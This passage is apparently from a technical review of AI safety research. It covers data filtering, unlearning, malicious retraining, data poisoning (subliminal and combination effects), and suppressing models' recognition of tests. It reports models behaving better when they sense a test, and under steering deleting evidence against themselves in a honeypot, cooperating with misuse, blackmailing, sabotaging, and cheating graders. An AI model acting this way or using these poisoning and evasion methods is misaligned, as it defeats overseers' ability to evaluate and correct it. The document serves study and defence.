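The strong filter skips the second stage of filtering and discards everything the blocklist flags. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The weak filter used the classifier only in the final training stage, where it removed 5.0%. In a test, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents labelled hazardous, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even the most computationally intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

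| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without the easily guessed questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP biology, whole answers ranked by probability | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores 25% on the first three tests. General ability hardly changed.

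Judging from the first row, a model that has read little or nothing on the subject scores roughly 40%. Many of the questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models all answered 32% of the questions correctly from the options alone. An otherwise capable model that scores 25% after unlearning does worse than these filtered models, which suggests that something is suppressing its answers.

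The third row suggests the same thing. Its test uses nearly the same method as Shone and Dunlap, who found unlearned models that chose the wrong letter but still ranked the right answer first. The filtered models instead beat chance when they can compare the options, but fall to about chance when they rate each answer separately. The comparison is loose because the subjects and models differ, but a model that lacks the facts and picks the most plausible option would behave as the filtered models do.

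The second row is harder to interpret because the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. They may have used hints in the options, since this test drops only the questions that all three other models guessed correctly. They may also have learned from documents that the filter missed, or worked out answers from ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues ruled out unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions as the reason for the lower scores. Extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points each, so the gap remained.

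### Retraining the filtered models

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model to scramble its own activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking lowered scores on multiple-choice questions slightly more than filtering did, so a developer who compared only those scores would have preferred it.

Then they trained both kinds of model further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Those articles can't teach a model the answers, so the circuit-broken model must already have had them.

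Training the filtered models on the hazardous papers themselves was a harder test, because it supplied the missing knowledge. The training ran for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, but the filtered models remained resistant throughout. They had to learn the subject from the beginning, and a model of this size learns it slowly.

The protection this gives depends on how much computing the attacker can do. One of these attacks took about 34 processor-hours (17 hours on two processors), compared with about 15,600 to train the model. An attacker with just 2% of the original processor time could use roughly nine times as much as this attack did, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen then.

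To try to strengthen the filter, the researchers had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, then added them to the training data. Oddly, this often raised the filtered models' scores. The models can't have learned correct facts from the rewritten papers, which contained none. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit hints in the questions. If so, a rise in the score after retraining is also weak evidence that hidden knowledge has returned.

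### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information provided in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of hazardous-biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a scientific abstract and apply it.

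The prompt can therefore also supply the signal, and the developer of a downloadable model doesn't control the prompt. A model connected to a search engine can fetch the information itself. Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use the abstracts, and combining it with filtering protected better than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

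O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right paper could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is more reassuring when the attacker needs a single fact than when they must find, understand and combine many papers. A company that runs its model on its own servers could even benefit from the weakness by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for approved researchers and withholding the database from everyone else.

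### Filtering single words

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even though an otherwise harmless article may include one hazardous paragraph. Small fragments can affect what a model learns. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from the occasional French sentence or phrase in its English training documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this case as a reason to filter individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. A small classifier labelled each token in the training text as medical or not. They then either left the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker.

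One measure of the effect is how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 1/7,000 of the full amount when a marker replaced the medical tokens, and about 1/30 when filtering removed whole documents. Filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the nearest subject, and had no visible effect on other sciences.

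They also compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations. The unlearned model was at first much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. But when they trained all the models on medical text, it was the first to match an unfiltered model. The model whose medical tokens had been replaced needed 13 times as much training text to do so. As with circuit breaking, the model that performed worst before retraining had kept the most knowledge.

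A linear probe would not have revealed this difference. Probes could separate medical tokens from others almost as well using the filtered models' internal values as using an unfiltered model's. A model can detect that a passage is about medicine even if it has very little medical knowledge, which is why Rathi and Radford could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions. In this case, a high probe score is weak evidence that a model has the knowledge a developer wants to remove.

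When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made token filtering much less effective. They warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, although filtering was more effective on the larger models they trained.

They also acknowledge that their classifier detects tokens *about* medicine, while the target is tokens that *improve the model's ability* in medicine. The two overlap, but some text improves a skill without mentioning it, and a classifier based on content can't find such text.

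### One removable module for each subject

A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so a laboratory that needs a model with knowledge of the missing subject has to use a different one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, presents GRAM, a method meant to avoid training both models. GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer for each sensitive subject.

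When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. The update goes mainly to the module, and the general weights are often frozen. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete. On general text, training sometimes switches on a module at random, so that the model works equally well with or without it.

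Most of the trouble with ablation comes from training that spreads a signal over many carriers. GRAM is designed to keep the signal in one carrier during training. If it succeeds, ablating that carrier should give the same result as never having trained on the data. The researchers could check this directly because they had also trained models on filtered data.

The experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text. Deleting a module removed its subject nearly as well as filtering had, and left general performance close to that of a model trained on everything. The removal also withstood malicious retraining about as well as filtering did, while a model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method, regained almost all of the removed knowledge. Because each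 of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ possible combinations of subjects.

GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. A filter lets unlabelled virology text through as general text. GRAM trains on unlabelled text with every module switched on, and the virology module still learned most from the virology text, so deleting that module removed more virology knowledge than filtering did. However, the missing labels were chosen at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document. Roland and colleagues leave that case to future work.

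The experiments covered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, the gap between a model with the virology module and one without it widened with size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones, plausibly because a larger model can work out more of virology from general text.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* lists further limits. The researchers measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models. Some dual-use knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. For example, understanding how an antiviral drug works involves knowing something about how the virus copies itself. Putting the explanation in the virology module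 would take it away from a medical student, but leaving it in the general weights would make it available to everyone.

### What the remaining text still contains

Filtering has one advantage over unlearning that doesn't depend on any experiment. Let $Y$ be a fact, such as the founding year of the World Health Organization in Deeb and Roger's example, $D$ all the text the model is trained on after filtering, and $\theta$ the resulting weights. Training computes $\theta$ from $D$ and some random numbers, and a computation can't add information about $Y$ that its inputs lack. Therefore

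$$I(\theta; Y) \le I(D; Y)$$

If the filtered text contains no information about the date, the weights contain none either, so no question or attack can extract it from them. An unlearned model has no such guarantee, because it was trained on text that included the date. Its developer has to show that later training erased that information, and tests can cover only known attacks.

The guarantee covers the filtered text as a whole. Deleting every sentence that gives the founding year is not enough if another document mentions the organisation's fiftieth anniversary in 1998. The information can also be spread across documents so that no single one reveals it, just as no single input reveals the label in the exclusive-or example.

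Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can put such pieces together. They fine-tuned a model on the distances between familiar cities and a city identified only by a code number. Nothing in the training data named or described that city. When asked which city it was, with none of the distances in the prompt and no chance to reason step by step, the model could answer that it was Paris. It could also use this to answer further questions about the city.

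A single distance leaves many possibilities. A city about 340 km from London could be Paris, but Amsterdam and Brussels are almost the same distance away. Adding that the city is about 1,050 km from Madrid rules out Amsterdam and Brussels, and the only other point that fits both distances is in the English Channel. A filter that checks the statements one at a time would keep both, because each contains only a number and a familiar place name.

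Weak clues can also add up. In another experiment by the same team, a model trained only on the results of single coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. One head changes the odds in favour of the biased coin only to 1.4 to 1. Seventy heads in 100 flips raise them to

$$1.4^{70} \times 0.6^{30} \approx 3{,}700$$

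to 1. Removing any one flip from the data would make almost no difference to the conclusion, so each flip would get a very low importance score.

The experiment was easier than the case that worries developers. The model already knew from earlier training where Paris was, and only had to connect a code number to it. A model trained without virology would have to construct knowledge it had never had. The distances were also concentrated in a small, purpose-made dataset, whereas hints about a filtered subject are scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. Even so, the method was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated patterns. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models tested, are far weaker than those of late 2026, so their failures are a poor guide to what a current model would miss.

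The near-chance results in the third row of the table are evidence against such inference. Any hints that remained after filtering were too few for models of 6.9 billion parameters to rank the right answers first. Whether this holds for a model hundreds of times more capable is an open question. The GRAM results give some reason to doubt it, because larger models did better on subjects they had lost.

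### Training examples that look harmless one at a time

In the city experiment, a person who saw all the distances could also work out the answer, but in subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data in which nobody can see it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, writes lists of numbers. A student model that starts from the same weights as the teacher trains on the lists and acquires the preference. The lists contain no mentions of owls to remove, so a filter would have to detect which model wrote the numbers.

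*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of such data can depend on what else is in the training set. The researchers told a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student trained on them alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered in German on 72% of the test questions that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

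Training on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German, and neither did training on ordinary lists alone, so an auditor who tested each part of the data separately would have found nothing to worry about. Training on the 5,000 lists for as many steps as the full mixture also produced no German, so the mixture's extra training steps can't explain the result.

The researchers found a similar effect with harmful behaviour. They used 970 examples in which an assistant cheats on a small task by satisfying the grading rule instead of doing what was asked. Before each example, they put an instruction that explicitly asked for cheating. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to make the model associate cheating with the instruction and behave normally when the instruction is absent. They then asked the trained model general questions and counted the answers that another model judged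 misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, with the instruction |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3% |
| Cheating examples only | 6.7% |
| 20% cheating examples, 80% honest ones | 15.7% |

Every training set had 970 examples, so the last model was trained on only about 194 examples of cheating. Replacing four-fifths of the bad data with good data raised the rate from about 7% to 16%. Under an ordinary instruction the rate was 4.5%, close to the original model's. These figures come from the worst point in each training run, so they are somewhat higher than the rates a developer would see at a fixed stopping point.

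Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Let $t$ be the weight that links the trait to the task of continuing a list of numbers, and $m$ the weight that links it to the name Michael. The $n_p$ poisoned examples include both the task and the name, so the model should make $t + m$ equal to 1. The $n_c$ clean examples include only the task and lack the trait, so they push $t$ towards 0. The penalty acts like $a$ extra examples that push $t$ towards 0 and $c$ that push $m$ towards 0. Training therefore minimises

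$$n_p(1 - t - m)^2 + (a + n_c)\,t^2 + c\,m^2$$

and the solution for the name is

$$m = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + n_c}}$$

A conversation with Michael contains the name but no list of numbers, so $m$ is the share of the trait that appears there. The name is a small part of each prompt, and a small feature needs a large weight to have much effect, so $c$ is much larger than $a$. Clarke and colleagues use $c = 1{,}500$ and $a = 50$ as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones,

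$$m = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3 + 30} \approx 0.03$$

With 100,000 clean examples, the last term in the denominator falls from 30 to 0.015 and $m$ rises to 0.76.

In the first case $t$ is about 0.96. The model has learned the trait but linked it almost entirely to the number task, where nobody would notice it, so a test in ordinary conversation does not detect it. The clean examples rule out the task as the explanation, so only the name remains.

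Clean data has to resemble the poisoned data for this to work. When the researchers used mathematics problems instead of honest answers to similar tasks, the rate of misaligned answers was 6.0%, no higher than with the cheating examples alone. General instructions raised it to 9.7%. The regression accounts for this pattern, since unrelated examples contain no information about $t$. It does not explain why one of the models learned German without any clean data once it was trained on 50,000 or more poisoned lists. The language-model experiments used two small models and data that the researchers designed to have a clear trigger, so they show that the effect is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary training data.

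A filter that scores each batch of data on its own can give zero to a batch that a model needs, in combination with other data, to acquire a harmful behaviour. This is the same mistake as testing one input of an exclusive-or, which doesn't predict the output without the other input.

### Facts and tendencies

Developers have had less success filtering out a tendency than a body of facts. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini acquires in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Two of these traits, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test, came largely from the teacher model that wrote the responses. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts and their responses did not remove the traits, but having a different teacher answer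 the same prompts did.

If many examples carry a trait, a model can still learn it from the rest after a few are removed. New responses to the same prompts may have a larger effect than removal because they give the model examples of the opposite behaviour. This explanation is a guess, since Engels and Nanda don't yet know which features of the data transmit the traits.

O'Brien and colleagues found a similar limit in models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic content. These models were not consistently better at resisting harmful retraining than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers hypothesize that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge. This hypothesis fits the results from Gemini.

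Filtering is therefore most likely to work on knowledge that is specific, hard to guess and confined to documents a classifier can recognise, such as how a particular mutation changes a virus. It is less likely to work on a skill that a model can build from more general ones. For example, a model that has learned to write and debug software already knows much of what it needs to find security flaws, and it learned this from millions of documents that a blocklist of hacking terms would not flag.

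## Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested

Developers test a model for harmful tendencies before release because they expect it to behave in use as it did in the tests. That expectation may be wrong if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in tests in 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

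Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Mentions are the easiest to count because many models write out their reasoning, but the count can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, the detection rate was 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for Opus 4.6.

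Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in six open models. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in the model's activations to get a direction. In each model's best layer, this direction separated test questions from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that the model recognized the test, and a prompt's position along the direction hardly predicted whether the answer would mention one.

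To estimate how a model behaves when it does not recognise a test, developers subtract such a direction from its activations while it takes the test:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ the direction, and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. This technique, called steering, can overshoot. If an activation extends 2 units along $v$ and the developer subtracts 5, it ends up at −3, which may be less test-like than in any ordinary conversation.

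Suppose a model misbehaves on a share $b_1$ of the prompts it recognises as tests and a share $b_0$ of the others. If suppression lowers the share it recognises from $r$ to $r'$ and does nothing else, misbehaviour rises by

$$(r - r')(b_0 - b_1)$$

Suppression leaves behaviour unchanged if recognition makes no difference to behaviour ($b_0 = b_1$), but also if suppression leaves recognition intact ($r' = r$). Partial suppression is nearly as uninformative. Suppose the model misbehaves on 10% of unrecognised prompts and never on recognised ones, and suppression lowers recognition from 100% to 90%. Misbehaviour then rises to 1%, and a test of 50 prompts has a 61% chance of showing none. With complete suppression, that chance would be 0.5%.

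### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an experiment with 14 directions. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, which researchers label by looking at the text that activates them. The labels included "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these features had become more active on misalignment tests as training went on. The other four directions were differences between paired prompts, such as one that introduced a fictional scenario and one that introduced a real one.

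The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios in which the model could misbehave, apparently without being caught. In one, the model could delete evidence against itself during a maintenance window when the system was not logging deletions. The table compares Sonnet 4.5 with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves, one direction suppressed | Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
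|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often on the honeypots. The effect on behaviour depended on the direction, with most giving a misbehaviour rate between 1% and 5% or no misbehaviour at all. An auditor who tried only a direction that gave no misbehaviour might have concluded that recognition did not matter.

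As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random features with a push of the same size. Mentions of testing fell less, and the model never misbehaved, so general damage is a poor explanation for the effect of suppressing the chosen features. The control is weaker for the four directions from paired prompts, because Anthropic did not make them the same size and some may have pushed harder than the random features did.

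In the maintenance-window scenario, the model normally refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. With one direction suppressed, it deleted them. Unspoken recognition that it was being tested may therefore have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also skipped its usual reasoning about whether deletion was right, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have made it reason less well.

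An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly. Suppressing almost any of the directions reduced mentions of testing to zero, and misbehaviour on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that do not depend on recognising tests. The results also fit a less reassuring explanation, that the final version recognised tests in more ways, so suppressing one direction removed less of its recognition.

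Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. Across 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier version, four of the features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. This is limited evidence against their importance, because a feature that is active on nearly every honeypot can restrain the model on all of them without explaining why one response differs from another.

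Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising that it is being tested. It adds that this need not involve strategic deception, because recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

### What later system cards added

In November 2025, Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and found weaker effects. In automated audits, where another model leads the tested model through risky scenarios, suppression raised misbehaviour modestly. Steering with random features also raised it, but by less, so steering itself must have caused part of the rise.

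In February 2026, Anthropic used four directions derived from paired prompts to suppress Claude Opus 4.6's recognition that it was being tested. It also used new controls, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. Only one of the four directions had much effect in the audits, mainly making the model more willing to help people who wanted to misuse it. Opus 4.6 might therefore be easier to misuse in real use than the tests suggest. But considering whether it is being tested may also be part of how the model detects misuse. If so, it would do this with a real attacker too, and suppression removed a safeguard that also works outside tests.

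On three other tests, which offered chances to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or commit blackmail, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction Anthropic suppressed. For blackmail, the company also checked whether Opus 4.6 still recognised the test, using an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Suppression had almost eliminated mentions of testing, but the oracle still found signs of unspoken recognition in a fairly high share of transcripts. The near-zero rate of blackmail is therefore weak evidence of what Opus 4.6 would do if it did not recognise the test.

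This method may overestimate how much recognition was left. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing recognition if the oracle's description of any one of them suggested a test. If the oracle's descriptions wrongly suggested a test for 2% of tokens, independently of one another, 64% of transcripts would be counted even if the model never recognised a test.

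In April 2026, Anthropic added a comparison with real use for Claude Mythos Preview. A similar tool turned the model's activations into text at the start of each of its turns. In the audits, 7.6% of turns showed that the model recognized it was being tested, mostly without saying so, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Of about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own coding work, only seven (0.3%) showed this recognition. This suggests that the tool seldom raises false alarms on ordinary coding, although Anthropic warns that the rate might be higher in real conversations with higher stakes. A separate linear probe agreed only weakly with the tool. Suppressing the recognition in an early version of the model again mainly increased cooperation with misuse.

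The system cards from later in 2026 still report that models recognise tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found significant recognition that the model did not always mention. Measures of mentions can also conflict. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, Anthropic found more mentions than in other recent models, while data from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite.

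Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts the analysis of activations under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment". Anthropic also rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so counting how often the model mentions being tested is a less dependable way to measure whether it recognizes a test.

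### Models that mark the tests they recognise

All these experiments lack an independent record of when the model recognised a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues addressed this by training a model to give a visible sign when it recognises one. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, the model adds type hints (notes on what kind of data each variable holds) to its Python code in tests but not in ordinary use. It also treats any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as a test. The researchers had trained in this cue themselves, so they knew when to expect type hints. Steering the model towards ordinary use made the hints less common, which shows that steering can change what a model does in a test as well as whether it mentions the test.

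Type hints appear only in code, and the company's name is an artificial cue. In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues introduced a model with a more general marker, the sign §. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. The trained model rarely mentions tests in its reasoning, so the marker can reveal recognition that counting those mentions would miss.

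The researchers told the model that it belonged to this family and tried different ways of changing how often the marker appeared. One was to steer it with a direction built from Hua and colleagues' prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers with the marker.

| Questions | No further statement | Told "deployment" | Told "not an evaluation" | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
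| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

On the exam questions, telling the model that it was not in an evaluation removed the marker almost completely, while steering only reduced it from 99.7% to 90.6%. The small effect of steering therefore did not mean that the marker was independent of test recognition, though an auditor who only steered the model might have concluded that the two had little to do with each other.

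The push cut the odds of a marker by a factor of about 34 on exam questions (MMLU) and 19 on real conversations (WildChat), so it was no weaker on the exam questions. But the odds on MMLU started at more than 300 to 1, so the marker was still far more likely than not afterward. A push that works well elsewhere can therefore appear to do almost nothing when a prompt contains overwhelming evidence of a test.

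A missing marker does not prove that the model failed to recognise a test. Before the training, the model sometimes noted in its reasoning that a question looked like an exam, and sometimes that a user seemed to be testing its safety. The marker is associated with the first kind of recognition but not the second, which is why it is rare on HarmBench. On tests for blackmail and similar misconduct, it appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the system prompt said that the model was being evaluated, so it is least useful on the tests that matter most for safety.

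Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the marker from the model's activations, using ten linear probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words, and activation oracles. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each method, at the best point for reading the activations, had a median AUC of 0.66 for the probes, 0.72 for the translation method and 0.63 for the oracles. None was reliable on all four sets. These results are a reason for caution about the oracle's findings on Opus 4.6, although Donnelly and colleagues used a different model and different oracles.

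The direction that worked best for steering had a median AUC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Similarly, the direction Heidari and colleagues used barely predicted mentions of testing, but steering the model towards it produced more of them. In the X-ray networks, a probe could read race, but removing that information hardly affected diagnosis. Here, a direction affects the output even though it is useless for predicting it, so a failed probe is no evidence that suppressing the direction would have no effect.

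### Format and context

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied which cues models use to recognize a test. They asked six open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain each answer. Another model sorted the explanations. Some cited format, such as multiple-choice options or obviously made-up names. Others cited context, either a known benchmark the model recalled or the purpose it inferred for the prompt.

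In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, format made up more than 90% of the explanations. In models with 12 billion or more, format made up about 60% and context about 35%. Explanations may not match what a model computes, so the researchers also scored each token with integrated gradients, an attribution method, in two models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. The top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. Each token therefore mattered less in the larger model, and deleting a few would leave more of the evidence in place.

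Singh and Chaudhary then took 200 prompts that the models confidently classified as tests. They edited the prompts to remove telltale wording, steered the models' activations away from "test", or did both. The table shows how often the models' answer changed from "test" to "real use".

| Model | Editing | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 46.5% | 17.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0% | 15.5% | 76.0% |
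| Phi-3 Mini | 59.5% | 23.5% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0% | 25.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5% | 39.0% | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 48.0% | 41.0% | 78.0% |

Editing worked better on the three smallest models, where it changed an average of 54% of answers, compared with 42.5% on the larger models. Steering worked better on the larger models, where it changed 35% of answers, compared with 19% on the smallest. Combining the two methods changed about 70% of answers in both groups. A developer who checked a method on a small model could therefore misjudge how well it would work on a larger one.

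For Gemma 3 4B, some prompts carried redundant cues. Even if steering alone and editing alone had never changed the same answer, they would account for only 71.5% of the 200 prompts. Applying both changed the answers to 76%, so at least nine prompts needed both, assuming that repeated runs give the same answers. On those prompts, removing either cue alone did not change the answer.

However, the editor also replaced test-like wording with wording that the models associated with real use, so some answers may have changed because of this new evidence rather than because cues were removed. The main comparison also has no random steering direction or neutral rewrite as a control, so it cannot show how many answers would have changed after an arbitrary disturbance. Finally, the models were asked directly whether a prompt was a test, and a model that answers "real use" may still behave as it does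 in tests.

The largest models in this study are small by the standards of 2026. If the trend towards relying on context continues in larger models, rewriting a test's format will do less and less to stop a model recognising it, because the scenario's purpose will still be apparent. Even the combined method failed on these small models in about 30% of cases.

### When behaviour does not change

If behaviour stays the same after suppression, recognising the test may not affect what the model does. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study in which adding or deleting written remarks about testing had at most small effects on open models' answers. But the study measured only the effect of the remarks, and a model could still recognise the test without them.

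A developer can check whether the suppression method works by training a copy of the model to produce a harmless marker in response to a particular test cue, then applying the same suppression direction to the copy at the same strength. If the marker still appears on 90% of prompts, unchanged behaviour on a blackmail test is little evidence that recognising the test doesn't affect what the model does. If the marker disappears, that conclusion becomes more plausible, though the original model may recognise the blackmail scenario through a different mechanism from the one that triggers the marker.

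Removing several cues together would test for such routes. Anthropic's figures for Sonnet 4.5 come from suppressing one direction at a time. Suppressing several directions together, and rewriting the scenario as well, could reveal a change in behaviour that no single step reveals, as ablating several MLP layers together did in GPT-2 small. The developer would again need to compare the results with those of equally large random changes.

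The developer can also add a cue by telling the model that it is being tested. If believing it is being tested doesn't affect the model's behavior, the model should behave the same with and without the statement. This comparison works only if the model sometimes misbehaves without the statement, because a misbehavior rate of zero cannot fall.

Real use provides evidence that does not depend on suppression. Anthropic reran 9,000 past requests from its own staff's coding work with Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage, so the true rate of sabotage that the check could detect is probably below 1 in 3,000 on such requests. But a model rarely has the chance to destroy evidence against itself in ordinary coding, so the result is weak evidence of how it would behave in a honeypot.

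More realistic tests could fill that gap. The UK AI Security Institute built simulated coding sessions that models struggled to distinguish from real ones when the task was harmless. If a test with an opportunity for sabotage were equally convincing, it would measure $b_0$ directly, without steering. So far, the institute has reported only that its sabotage scenarios are more realistic than those in the basic version of Petri.

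## What a claim that a capability has been removed has to show

A developer who wants to release a model has to turn its test results, probes and ablations into an argument that the release is safe. Engineers in other industries call this a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers update a system's safety case from the start of development until decommissioning. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI, defining a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe if deployed in a particular setting.

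### Inability arguments

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of safety argument by imagining a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or would not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security service may assure us that it is safe (deference). A claim that a dangerous capability has been removed is an inability argument, because it means that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards.

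The argument starts with a red team, a group that takes the attacker's side and lists ways of using the model to cause harm. The team designs proxy tasks that are safe to run and that any model capable of carrying out those plans could also do. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on demonstrations of how to do them. The developer must still justify the assumptions that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if it existed, that the model will remain incapable while it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. Since no red team thinks of everything, Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. A model that fails much easier versions of a cyberattack is more likely to be safe than one that narrowly fails the real attack.

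*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works this out for hacking. The paper was a collaboration between the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. One risk in the template is that a model lets someone without technical skills find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are exercises in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text.

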